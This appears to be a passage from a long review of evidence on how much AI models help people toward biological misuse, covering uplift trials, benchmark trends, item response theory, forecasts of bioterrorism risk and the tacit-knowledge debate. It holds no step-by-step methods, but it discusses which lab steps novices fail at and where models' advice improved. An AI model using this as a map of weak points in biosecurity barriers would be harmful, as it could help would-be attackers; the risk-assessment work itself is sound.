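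Mixing tasks can also create an apparent decline. Anthropic's most prominent ratios are 2.53 for Opus 4, 1.97 for Opus 4.5 and 1.73 for Mythos Preview, but the 2.53 comes from the trial in which contractors planned how to acquire a weapon. On the protocol task, the ratio rose from 1.82 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's standard for a worrying result changed too. For Opus 4.5, it said that an average below 4.5 fatal mistakes would be an important signal. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met that standard, but by then Anthropic had lowered the limit to 1.8 and no longer listed a ratio among its criteria. There is a good argument for the stricter limit, since a single fatal mistake would probably ruin a protocol, and Anthropic had warned that it might revise the standard. Still, a reader who tracked only whether each model met the company's limit would miss the improvement.

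The series then stopped, as Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 does not list the protocol trial among its evaluations. The card does include a trial in which people wrote plans for a biological catastrophe, but the participants were five teams of three, while the Mythos Preview trial used ten individuals. Any difference between the two results could come from working in teams.

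Mythos 5 also scored 0.77 on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, down from 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks, and it did not regard the drop as a real loss of ability. That interpretation is plausible. It is also not especially self-serving, because it means the company still considers the model dangerous enough to need safeguards. But the skipped steps might matter to a novice, who is less able than an expert to fill them in.

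### Adding the model's date to a regression

Meta-regression is the usual way to look for a trend across different studies. It estimates how the size of the effect changes with features of each study, such as the model's release date or the kind of task. A simple version is:

effect = a + b × release date + c × wet-lab task

Here b is the change in effect per year, and c is the difference in effect between wet-lab tasks (coded as 1) and computer-based tasks (coded as 0).

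METR used a related method for software. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) explains that METR first estimated the length of task each model could complete half the time, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that length against the model's release date. The fit treated each estimate as exact, which would be a serious mistake with uplift trials because their estimates can be very imprecise. In the Los Alamos pilot, for example, the odds ratio for first attempts was 6, with a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 100.

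Weighting trials by their precision would deal with that problem but not with the differences in design. Suppose a 2024 planning trial found a gain of 12 percentage points and a 2026 wet-lab trial found a gain of 6. The models might have become 10 points more helpful, with the switch to laboratory work reducing the gain by 16. Or the models might not have improved at all, with the switch reducing the gain by 6. Many other combinations would fit the data equally well. A planning trial with the 2026 model would settle the question, but repeating the two original trials would not.

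The later trials differ from the earlier ones in design as well as date. In the January 2024 trials, most participants who had a model used one with safeguards, while most of the main 2025 trials either removed the filters or found that they rarely got in the way. A regression on date alone would count any benefit from fewer refusals as progress in the models. Nine trials are too few to adjust for safeguards, expertise, task and time limits at once.

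Researchers need to be cautious even with more data. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger meta-analysis of work by people and AI together, compares a category, such as a type of task, with others only when it has at least three results from at least two experiments. Even then, it treats the differences between categories as descriptive, because features of the experiments overlap and the analysis makes many comparisons. By that standard, a model generation with only one trial would be excluded from the comparison.

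*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of software developers at one company, shows how misleading dates can be. It tried to separate the effect of new model releases from that of growing AI use. The researchers added an invented release in August 2025, when no model came out. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the method was detecting a general change over time and could not show what the new models had contributed.

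Researchers could replace the release date with a measure of general ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. This would be an improvement because models released in the same month can differ greatly in ability. But ability and date are closely linked. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind models' scores. A regression on ability would therefore still partly reflect other things that changed over the same period, including search engines, users' skill and the design of the trials.

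### Putting models and questions on one scale

Researchers have much more data on models than on people, and item response theory gives them a way to combine it. Psychologists developed the theory for human exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question (or "item") at the same time. In its basic form, which *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies to AI, the formula is:

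chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, about 88% when ability is two units higher, and about 12% when it is two units lower.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that the share of models that fail a question is a poor measure of its difficulty, because that share depends on which models took the test. A question that ten weak models fail may be easier than one that five strong models fail. Item response theory takes the strength of the models into account.

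This also makes it possible to link different benchmarks. Suppose an old model scored 50% on benchmark A and a new model scored 50% on benchmark B, and neither took the other test. A third model took both and scored 50% on A and 12% on B. If the questions within each benchmark are equally difficult, B is two units harder than A. The new model is therefore two units more able than the old one and should score about 88% on A.

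Besides difficulty, many analyses estimate each question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates both for 5,067 questions from eight safety benchmarks, using up to 192 models. The paper also uses the expected pattern of answers to detect when a developer has changed a model that people use online. The same method could help a team check whether the old model it uses as a reference has changed between trials.

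Discrimination can also expose bad questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives examples from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, of questions that some models got wrong despite doing well on the rest of the test. Outsiders can find such questions only if developers publish results for each question, not just the total score.

The scale depends on assumptions that may be wrong. The basic formula assumes that one kind of ability explains all the answers, but a biology benchmark might test factual knowledge, reading images and writing code. Ai2, an AI research institute, has developed a version called BenchMIRT that estimates several abilities separately. Item response theory also assumes that, at a given level of ability, getting one question right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. If five questions are about the same failed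 experiment, though, a model that misunderstands it may get all five wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption is doubtful for some AI benchmarks.

Estimated ability also differs from the percentage of correct answers. *Position* (2025) explains that two models with the same percentage can get different ability estimates if the questions they miss differ in discrimination, which is how well a question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A chart of estimated ability might therefore show progress where a chart of raw scores shows none.

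### What RAND found in the biology benchmarks

In August 2026, Ellison and colleagues applied item response theory to biology benchmarks for RAND to study what AI can do now that it could not do before. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a group of harder tasks still does. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real risks.

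The formula helps to explain this pattern. In the table, a model's ability rises from 2 to 3.

| Question | Difficulty | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| Difficult | 2.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| Far too difficult | 7 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1 |

Most of the gain is on the difficult question, although the model improved by the same amount in every row. Once models have mastered the easier tasks, they can only make large gains on harder ones. RAND's finding is therefore good evidence that models are still improving at biology tasks, and that an average over a whole benchmark can hide how much they are improving. The fact that gains are concentrated in harder tasks does not by itself show that progress is speeding up, or that models are improving especially fast at the tasks most useful for misuse.

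*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that, for benchmarks in general, questions far below or far above the level of the best models do little to distinguish them, so the useful part of a benchmark moves as models improve. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated when the three strongest reference models of the period get it right on the first attempt, but notes that weaker models may still fail it. A biology question that is too easy to distinguish between the newest models might therefore still distinguish between small open-weight models.

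RAND's analysis is about how well models answer test questions. The claim that these tasks are relevant to real risks rests on a theory about what an attacker would need, and confirming that theory would take evidence about people.

The same increase on the ability scale could also have very different effects on people, depending on where they get stuck. If novices mostly failed at a step like the easy question in the table, a newer model would give them the right advice only three percentage points more often, compared with 24 points at a step like the difficult question.

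Researchers could also place people on such a scale if people with and without models answered the same questions. Zhang and colleagues collected this kind of data for one model generation. Repeating the study with later models would show a trend in how well people answer biology questions with AI, but not in how well they do laboratory work.

### Results that outsiders cannot see

Any trend also depends on which results developers and researchers publish. The mid-2026 review says Meta mentioned a trial with novices when it released Llama 4 but gave no results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says a US government centre spent a week trying to get dangerous help from the model. It describes what the centre assessed but not what it found. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google and Anthropic both reported running tests without giving the results, though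 Anthropic had disclosed far more than Google.

Developers have good reason to withhold some of their methods and results, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone plan an attack could help someone else plan one. But Epoch AI doubted that this risk fully explained how little developers disclosed.

In many fields, researchers are more likely to publish positive results than null results, which makes average effects look too large. In this field, the bias could go either way. A team might leave a dull null result unpublished, while a developer or government might withhold a large effect because it is dangerous or commercially awkward. Suppose ten trials found an average gain of 10 percentage points, and their sponsors withheld three with gains of 25 points each. The seven published trials would average 3.6 points.

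Developers may also become more secretive as models improve. If they publish nearly everything about weak models but withhold the most worrying results about strong ones, the published trend could stay flat while actual uplift rises. Developers also stop reporting tests that have become too easy for their models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card omits tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated, which is sensible for judging a new model but leaves gaps in the record.

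Independent reviewers could reduce this bias without publishing dangerous details. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the rare expertise needed for novel chemical or biological weapons. But it notes that this judgment relied on few experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It proposes giving an outside assessor all the unpublished data and letting them publish a conclusion. If one assessor had access to several developers' trials, they could also say whether the unpublished results pointed in the same direction as the published ones.

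## Can the trend support forecasts?

Past forecasts about AI and biology give reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, has run two surveys on the subject, and some of the predictions can now be checked. Models matched leading virologists on a benchmark years earlier than forecasters expected, but they helped novices in the laboratory far less than predicted.

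### Forecasts of the wet-lab trial

Before anyone knew the results of the 2025 wet-lab trial, FRI asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The main question was what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

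| Median forecast | Internet only | With models | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Only nine people in the trial completed all three tasks, so its figures are imprecise. They are consistent with a true success rate of about 3% to 14% without models and 2% to 13% with them. The overall forecast of 12% without models may have been about right, but the forecast of 27% with models was clearly too high. The superforecasters' 16% was also slightly above the range.

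The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, mainly because they overestimated what novices could do without AI. They expected models to add about 10 points, close to the superforecasters' 8, but their forecast implied a smaller relative uplift (1.3 times against 2). People with years of laboratory experience may find it hard to judge how a beginner would manage alone.

These forecasts don't show that superforecasters are better than virologists at predicting uplift. The groups were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. All the forecasts were also about a single trial, so anyone who expected novices to do poorly would have forecast well, whatever they knew about AI.

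### Forecasts of benchmark progress

The earlier survey produced the opposite error. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030.

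FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. According to FRI's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, models had probably also reached another listed ability, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk. Most experts had expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

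FRI concluded that experts were underestimating the models that already existed. A forecaster who underestimates current models will predict too late a date even if they are right about the speed of progress.

The two errors may be connected. By the time FRI surveyed people about the wet-lab trial, o3's VCT result was public, and a forecaster who had seen a model match top virologists might reasonably have expected it to help novices a great deal. Nobody has tested that explanation. A forecast of uplift based on benchmarks requires two predictions, one about how fast scores will rise and one about how much the higher-scoring models will help people. If one prediction is too low and the other too high, the errors could cancel and make the forecast accurate by luck, and the same method might fail badly next time.

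The surveys also suggest that people don't always change their minds as they say they will. In the first one, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched the top team on the VCT. A model did so within months, yet when FRI asked the 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak later in 2025, their median was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the groups were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, the later forecasters seem to have given the VCT result less weight than the earlier group had said it deserved.

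### What forecasters expect from a repeat

Three months after the first survey on the wet-lab trial, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second. By then they had seen the trial's results and one another's predictions. FRI asked them to forecast the results of the same trial with newer models. For the group with models, their median forecast was a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

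The narrow range for 2026 shows that forecasters agreed with one another, not that they were sure. In a group of 77, one person's result changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points, which is about the width of the whole range. If the true rate were 7%, chance alone would usually produce between two and ten successes, or about 3% to 13%. A single repeat of the same size could not reliably distinguish the forecast for 2026 from the one for 2030.

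Forecasters also made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several mistakes that had misled participants. Under generous assumptions, better advice about the cloning puzzle alone would raise completion of all three tasks to about 11%, the level forecasters expected in 2030. Those assumptions may be too generous, but 7% now looks more likely to be too low than too high for a trial with 2026 models. Nobody can check the forecast until someone repeats the trial.

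Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how particular trial results would change their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one started by a laboratory accident. If 25% of people with models completed the core tasks and 5% of the control group did, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the people with models succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. Forecasters therefore thought such a trial would provide some evidence about real danger, but they expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to only about double the risk.

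The actual result changed opinions less. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

### How steady progress can produce a sudden result

Forecasting success at a whole project is harder than forecasting success at one step. A hypothetical project might have five steps, all of which must succeed. If the steps are independent and each has a 60% chance of success, the chance of finishing the project is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

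| Success at each step | Success at all five | People who finish, out of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 1 |
| 60% | 8% | 6 |
| 80% | 33% | 25 |
| 90% | 59% | 45 |

Suppose that each new model generation raises the success rate at every step by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60% to 80%. A benchmark of single steps would show steady progress, while successes in a trial of the whole project would rise from one to six to 25. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two trials would predict only 11 successes in the third.

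People who succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at another, because some people are better at laboratory work than others. In the wet-lab trial, 23 people across the two groups produced the virus, and nine of them (39%) also succeeded at cloning. Of the other 130 people, 17 (13%) succeeded at cloning, or about 16% if those who dropped out or missed too many sessions are left out. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated within each group, about four people would have completed the whole sequence instead of nine. Hong and colleagues allowed for this in their combined analysis with a statistical model in which participants differ in general skill.

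Such differences make the rise less sudden. Suppose half the people in the example succeed at each step 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. The average per step is still 60%, but about 17% of people finish, twice as many as before. In the extreme case, where the same people succeed at every step, 60% finish, and the completion rate rises exactly as fast as the success rate at single steps. The wet-lab data fall between that extreme and independence, so the rise could still be sharp, but less sharp than in the table.

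Completion also depends on how much time people have. If everyone in the original example could try each step twice, with the same 60% chance each time, success per step would rise to 84% and completion from 8% to 42%, with no change in the model. A model that saves people time could have a similar effect by letting them try again. A trial with a strict deadline might miss part of that benefit.

Two tasks with the same overall completion rate can also improve by very different amounts as models get better. A task with four steps at a 95% success rate and one at 10% has a completion rate of about 8%, as does a task with five steps at 60%. In the first task, a model that raised the weak step to 90% would raise completion to 73%, while one that made the other four steps perfect would raise it only to 10%. A forecaster therefore needs to know which steps people fail. In the cloning task, for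 example, better advice could prevent many of the wrong choices that Rodriguez and colleagues found, but the bench work might still stop more than half of the people who reached it.

### From uplift to attacks

Forecasting attacks takes much more than a forecast of uplift. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research non-profit GovAI, is the most detailed public attempt to connect the two. It covers one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation, starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

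The model combines six estimates: how many people have various levels of training, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, how many would be caught or stopped, how many would try in a given year, how likely an attack would be to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. An uplift trial provides evidence mainly about the second. Righetti had to base the others on historical cases, comparisons with other rare events, and expert judgment.

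Righetti then estimates the effect of AI crossing two thresholds together. One is a trial showing that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make an influenza virus. The other is a panel of experts judging that AI had helped people write satisfactory attack plans. Without new safeguards, the estimated annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

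| Estimate | Before, with 90% range | After, with 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Eleven reviewers (median) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

In Righetti's model, crossing the thresholds multiplies the risk by about seven, but the top of each range is at least 70 times the bottom. These figures are too imprecise to determine whether the risk after crossing is above or below 1.4%, the top of the range before crossing. The increase is less uncertain than the overlapping ranges suggest, because many of the same unknowns affect both estimates. For example, if Righetti has overestimated how often people attempt such attacks, both estimates are too high.

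The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's analysis gave their own estimates, which were similar to Righetti's. This agreement is only modest support, because estimates made as part of a review aren't independent of the analysis being reviewed.

In the model, the number of people who could carry out such an attack would rise about elevenfold, more than the risk would. Most of the newly capable people would not have a doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes that they would be less likely to try. Even for biologists with such doctorates, the assumed chance of trying is less than one in a million a year. Uplift trials cannot measure how likely people are to try, yet doubling that likelihood for everyone would double the estimated risk.

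Experts whom Righetti interviewed compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Removing one slice may not matter much if the others are solid, but removing two can have a far larger effect than the sum of removing each alone. Forecasts of harm also depend on what governments and companies will do, because safeguards can restore obstacles. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

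FRI's forecasters expected the risk to roughly double after a large gain in the laboratory, while Righetti's estimate rises sevenfold. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because FRI's question covered accidents and attacks by anyone, and better advice for novices would leave many of those risks unchanged. If lone attackers accounted for about a quarter of FRI's 0.3%, and that quarter rose sevenfold, the total would be about 0.7%, as the forecasters estimated.

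Events are unlikely to settle which estimates are right, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely whether the annual risk is 0.15% or 1%. The chance of such a decade is 98.5% at the lower risk and still about 90% at the higher one.

### Which forecasts the data can support

The best-supported forecast is that leading models will score higher on biology benchmarks a year from now and will pass new tests sooner than many experts expect. Predicting that each release will improve on the last is less safe, as GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed results show.

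Researchers can also make well-supported forecasts about a step when they know why people failed at it. If Active Site repeated its trial with 2026 models, more participants would probably choose the right DNA, and more would probably complete the cloning task. Analysts can check the quality of the models' advice before the trial starts, so this forecast doesn't depend on extending a trend.

The data support a modest increase in end-to-end completion as the best guess, but not a precise number. If the true rate in a group of 77 were anywhere between 6% (about the 2025 rate) and 11%, anything from one to 14 successes would be unsurprising. That range assumes no improvement in the other two core tasks. If newer models help with those as well, the result could be higher, and the five-step example shows why it might rise quickly. A team planning a repeat would learn more by recording forecasts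 for each step than by asking only how many people will finish. METR's researcher on the first trial found such advance predictions a useful reference point, and they also make it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

The forecast of 11% for 2030 has much less evidence behind it. It is an informed guess based on one large wet-lab trial. It also looks about five years ahead. In early 2025, the median respondent thought the VCT result was about that far away, and o3 achieved it a few months later.

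## Which findings stay valid as models improve?

How long a finding about uplift stays valid depends on what it would take to make it outdated. If a newer model is enough, the finding can go out of date within a few months. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, describes a RAND test in which eight models prepared designs for a desktop machine that makes short pieces of DNA. Models older than GPT-5, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, consistently missed one necessary step, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all got it right. GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3, so RAND could report both the weakness and its disappearance in one study.

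Findings about people, physical work or how to run a study usually last longer.

| What the finding depends on | Example | What would put it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| A model's errors | o3 and Claude Opus 4 overlooked a step in preparing DNA designs | A model that gets the step right, as GPT-5 did |
| A model's score relative to experts | GPT-4o only matched the median virologist on the VCT | A higher-scoring model, as o3 was within a year |
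| A model's lack of effect | RAND's teams planned no better with the chatbots of 2023 | A trial in which a newer model improves people's plans, as Claude Opus 4 did in 2025 |
| People without AI | 55% of the wet-lab trial's control group succeeded at cell culture | Better teaching videos, or novices with a different background |
| Physical requirements | At Los Alamos, two of the three days ended with an overnight wait for bacteria to grow | A faster laboratory method, which a better chatbot alone would not provide |
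| Methods of measurement | A task that most people can finish unaided is a poor test of uplift | A change in what researchers want to measure |

Some parts of a finding can stay valid longer than others. The experts' average score of about 22% on the VCT is still a useful reference point, but the model scores first compared with it are long out of date.

A reason can also stay true after the conclusion drawn from it no longer holds. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, quoted by Peppin and colleagues, said that language models did not "at this time" significantly increase the risk of someone making a biological weapon, because they offered no information that wasn't already on the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that the information is already online, but adds that models help novices find it faster and put it in context.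 The commission's reason may still be true, but it supports the conclusion only if models can't help in ways other than providing new information.

Findings in the lower half of the table can stay true but lose their relevance. For example, the 2025 control group's results will lose theirs if hardly anyone still works without AI.

Methods stay valid longest because researchers can apply them to new models. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that are safe, resemble a plausible threat, divide into separate parts, have objective results and are too hard for most people without AI. This advice doesn't depend on o1, the model they tested. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) asked experts how mature eight biological technologies were, to estimate how far those technologies might lower barriers to misuse. Other researchers can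 ask the same questions again when the answers go out of date.

### Why shown ability lasts longer than shown inability

One success in a fair test is enough to show that a model can do something, but a claim that it can't covers every prompt, tool and user, and nobody can test them all. If a model succeeds at a task on 10% of attempts, there is about a 35% chance that ten attempts will all fail (0.9¹⁰), and researchers would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

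RAND's DNA test shows that such a limit does not always hold. An agent running on o3 designed DNA for a harmless fluorescent protein, even though o3 was among the models with the weakness. The researchers made the DNA and put it into bacteria, which glowed green under ultraviolet light.

Abilities also tend to carry over to later models, because developers try to make each model at least as capable as the last. A positive result from 2025 is usually better evidence about 2026 models than a null result from 2025. Scores do occasionally drop, as Claude Mythos 5's did on one virology task. A positive result can also be wrong, since a small trial can show a large gain by chance.

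Even a sound finding that a model helps with misuse can go out of date, because stronger safeguards can stop ordinary users from getting help the model is able to give. In RAND's test, Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused every request involving influenza sequences. Opus 4 and o3 also refused about half the requests for the harmless protein. The public version of a newer model might therefore refuse help that an older one gave, even if the newer model has more knowledge. But RAND's researchers made no serious attempt to get around the refusals and warned against treating them as effective protection.

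Findings about a model can also lose relevance when its developer retires it. Brent and McKelvey tested three models. If OpenAI withdraws ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic withdraws Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the findings about those two will matter only as evidence about their successors. The third, Llama 3.1 405B, can't be withdrawn because it is an open-weight model.

The other exception occurs when the control group improves. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices who designed DNA fragments with help from models scored 61 percentage points higher than the control group, which scored 16.7%. If ordinary search tools later raised the control group's score to 60%, the gap would shrink to 18 points, even though the models would be just as capable as before.

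A null result can also last if people fail because they lack something that better models cannot supply. Researchers disagree about whether hands-on skill is one of those things.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that written instructions have never been enough to make biological weapons. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she traces this view to an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes.

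One Soviet institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory still took five years to achieve production. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three years of testing.

If trained staff struggled with detailed instructions, a novice with a chatbot should struggle more. On this view, a chatbot only adds more written instructions, and a novice can't tell which parts are wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some knowledge belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and that each stage of a weapons programme needs different expertise.

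Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody, because it had made mistakes at several stages.

SecureBio's scientists reply that "tacit knowledge" is too broad a term. Their paper, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026), arranges laboratory skills by how hard they are to learn.

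| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so an attacker could avoid work that requires years of experience. Some other skills are hard to learn only because nobody has written them down. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink similarly expected AI to do little for muscle memory but to help with unwritten tips and knowledge scattered across several fields. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach sterile technique better than text, which would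 explain why both groups in the wet-lab trial rated YouTube so highly.

Harvard's Belfer Center says AI tools can help people substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. That is a much bigger claim than SecureBio's, and the wet-lab trial gives it little support, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a barrier, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words. They disagree mainly about whether an attacker would need the skills at the bottom of the table. The three years of adjustment at Stepnogorsk fit SecureBio's own estimate of "months to years". But Stepnogorsk was a factory in a state weapons programme, and a small group might manage without much of what the factory needed, so Stepnogorsk's history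 is better evidence about large programmes than about small attacks.

SecureBio's evidence has a different weakness because it mostly concerns students who had teachers and equipped laboratories, and someone working in secret might have neither. SecureBio's scientists point out that American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year, some still in high school, enter a competition to engineer biological systems. These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills with that support.

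The wet-lab trial's control group is more informative because its members had a laboratory but no teacher. Most of them passed the test in measuring small volumes, and just over half succeeded at cell culture, within at most 156 hours of laboratory sessions. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to manage cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. These results support SecureBio's position on basic skills and suggest that Olvera, who describes measuring liquids as much harder than it sounds, overstates how long that difficulty lasts. But very few completed all three core tasks, so learning the basic techniques was not enough for most people, though nobody knows how many would have finished with another eight weeks.

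The two positions imply different results for future trials. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, newer models will improve people's plans but barely raise end-to-end completion, especially if participants have to set up their own laboratory and combine the tasks into one project. Trained people should gain more than novices, because they can recognise bad advice. That last result would not settle the dispute, because *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both sides, also suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices.

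Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad advice had misled many participants, and they think trials with newer models could find greater uplift. Jia and colleagues' argument doesn't necessarily lead to that prediction. If people can learn basic skills within weeks without AI, a longer trial would raise completion in both groups. Measured uplift might then stay small even though many more people succeeded. A reader who saw only the uplift figure could take it as proof that hands-on skill was still a barrier.

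Researchers could test the explanations more directly by giving every participant the same correct plan, then randomly assigning half a model to use in the lab. If both groups did badly, hands-on skill would be the likely obstacle. If only the group with the model did well, the model's advice would be making up for inexperience. If both did well, the main obstacle in the earlier trial was probably planning.

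### Could machines or hired services remove the physical limits?

Physical work limits how much AI can help an attacker because designs need repeated testing in the real world. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the move from design to physical work "a significant pinch point". But in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues doubted that, as automated laboratories, contract services and community laboratories spread, shortages of equipment and materials would remain such an obstacle.

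Laboratory automation has advanced since then. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests in plain language into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials, restocked it and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals, and did not test whether novices could use the system for dangerous work.

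A university opened a laboratory in Tokyo in April 2026 with ten robots and no resident staff, according to BioMedサーカス.com's *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* (2026), an article in a Japanese series about how AI is changing biologists' work. The university plans to have about 2,000 robots by 2040. But the article also reports that researchers at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, complain that the more they automate, the more time they spend looking after the robots. They hope to have a single room that can largely maintain itself by the end of the 2027 fiscal year.

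Robots are not always better than people at the manual work either. The article mentions a 2014 case in which a robot took twice as long as a person to follow a liquid-handling procedure, and its results varied up to three times as much.

For now, automation mostly moves the need for skill from the person who wants an experiment done to the people who run the laboratory. Automation could still weaken the physical limit a great deal if unskilled outsiders were free to use such laboratories. A novice's success would then depend less on manual skill than on how carefully the operators checked requests.

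Contract services have a similar effect. Olvera notes that many companies already make DNA to order, but argues that no legitimate automated laboratory would turn it into a pathogen. This assumes good regulation, which Olvera acknowledges is not yet in place. A finding that novices cannot do something by hand might therefore go out of date when companies change how they screen customers, even if neither the novices nor the models have improved.

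Image-reading models are most likely to help with the middle of SecureBio's table, where a beginner has to recognise a common failure such as contamination. They help only if the user thinks to take a photograph. According to the Japanese article, software can spot some unhealthy-looking cells, but the judgement of what looks normal comes from people who have seen those cells many times. Models may learn much of this from enough examples, but fixing a problem is harder than recognising it.

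None of this evidence from 2026 shows that a novice working alone can get around the physical limits. But even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed thought that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. Findings about physical limits should last longer than findings about a model's mistakes, but they are not permanent.

### Questions to ask about an old finding

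- Which model did the researchers test, and has anyone tried a newer one on the same task?
- Did they show that something was possible, or only fail to show it?
- Where did people get stuck? If they had bad advice, do newer models give better advice at that point? If the physical work defeated them, could a machine, a company or a few more weeks of practice solve the problem?
- Did the model have safeguards, and would someone using a current model face stronger or weaker ones?
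- Can people still use the model, or does the finding matter only as evidence about its successors?
- What could the control group use, and do people without a chatbot still work that way?

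## How should decisions be made on evidence that expires?

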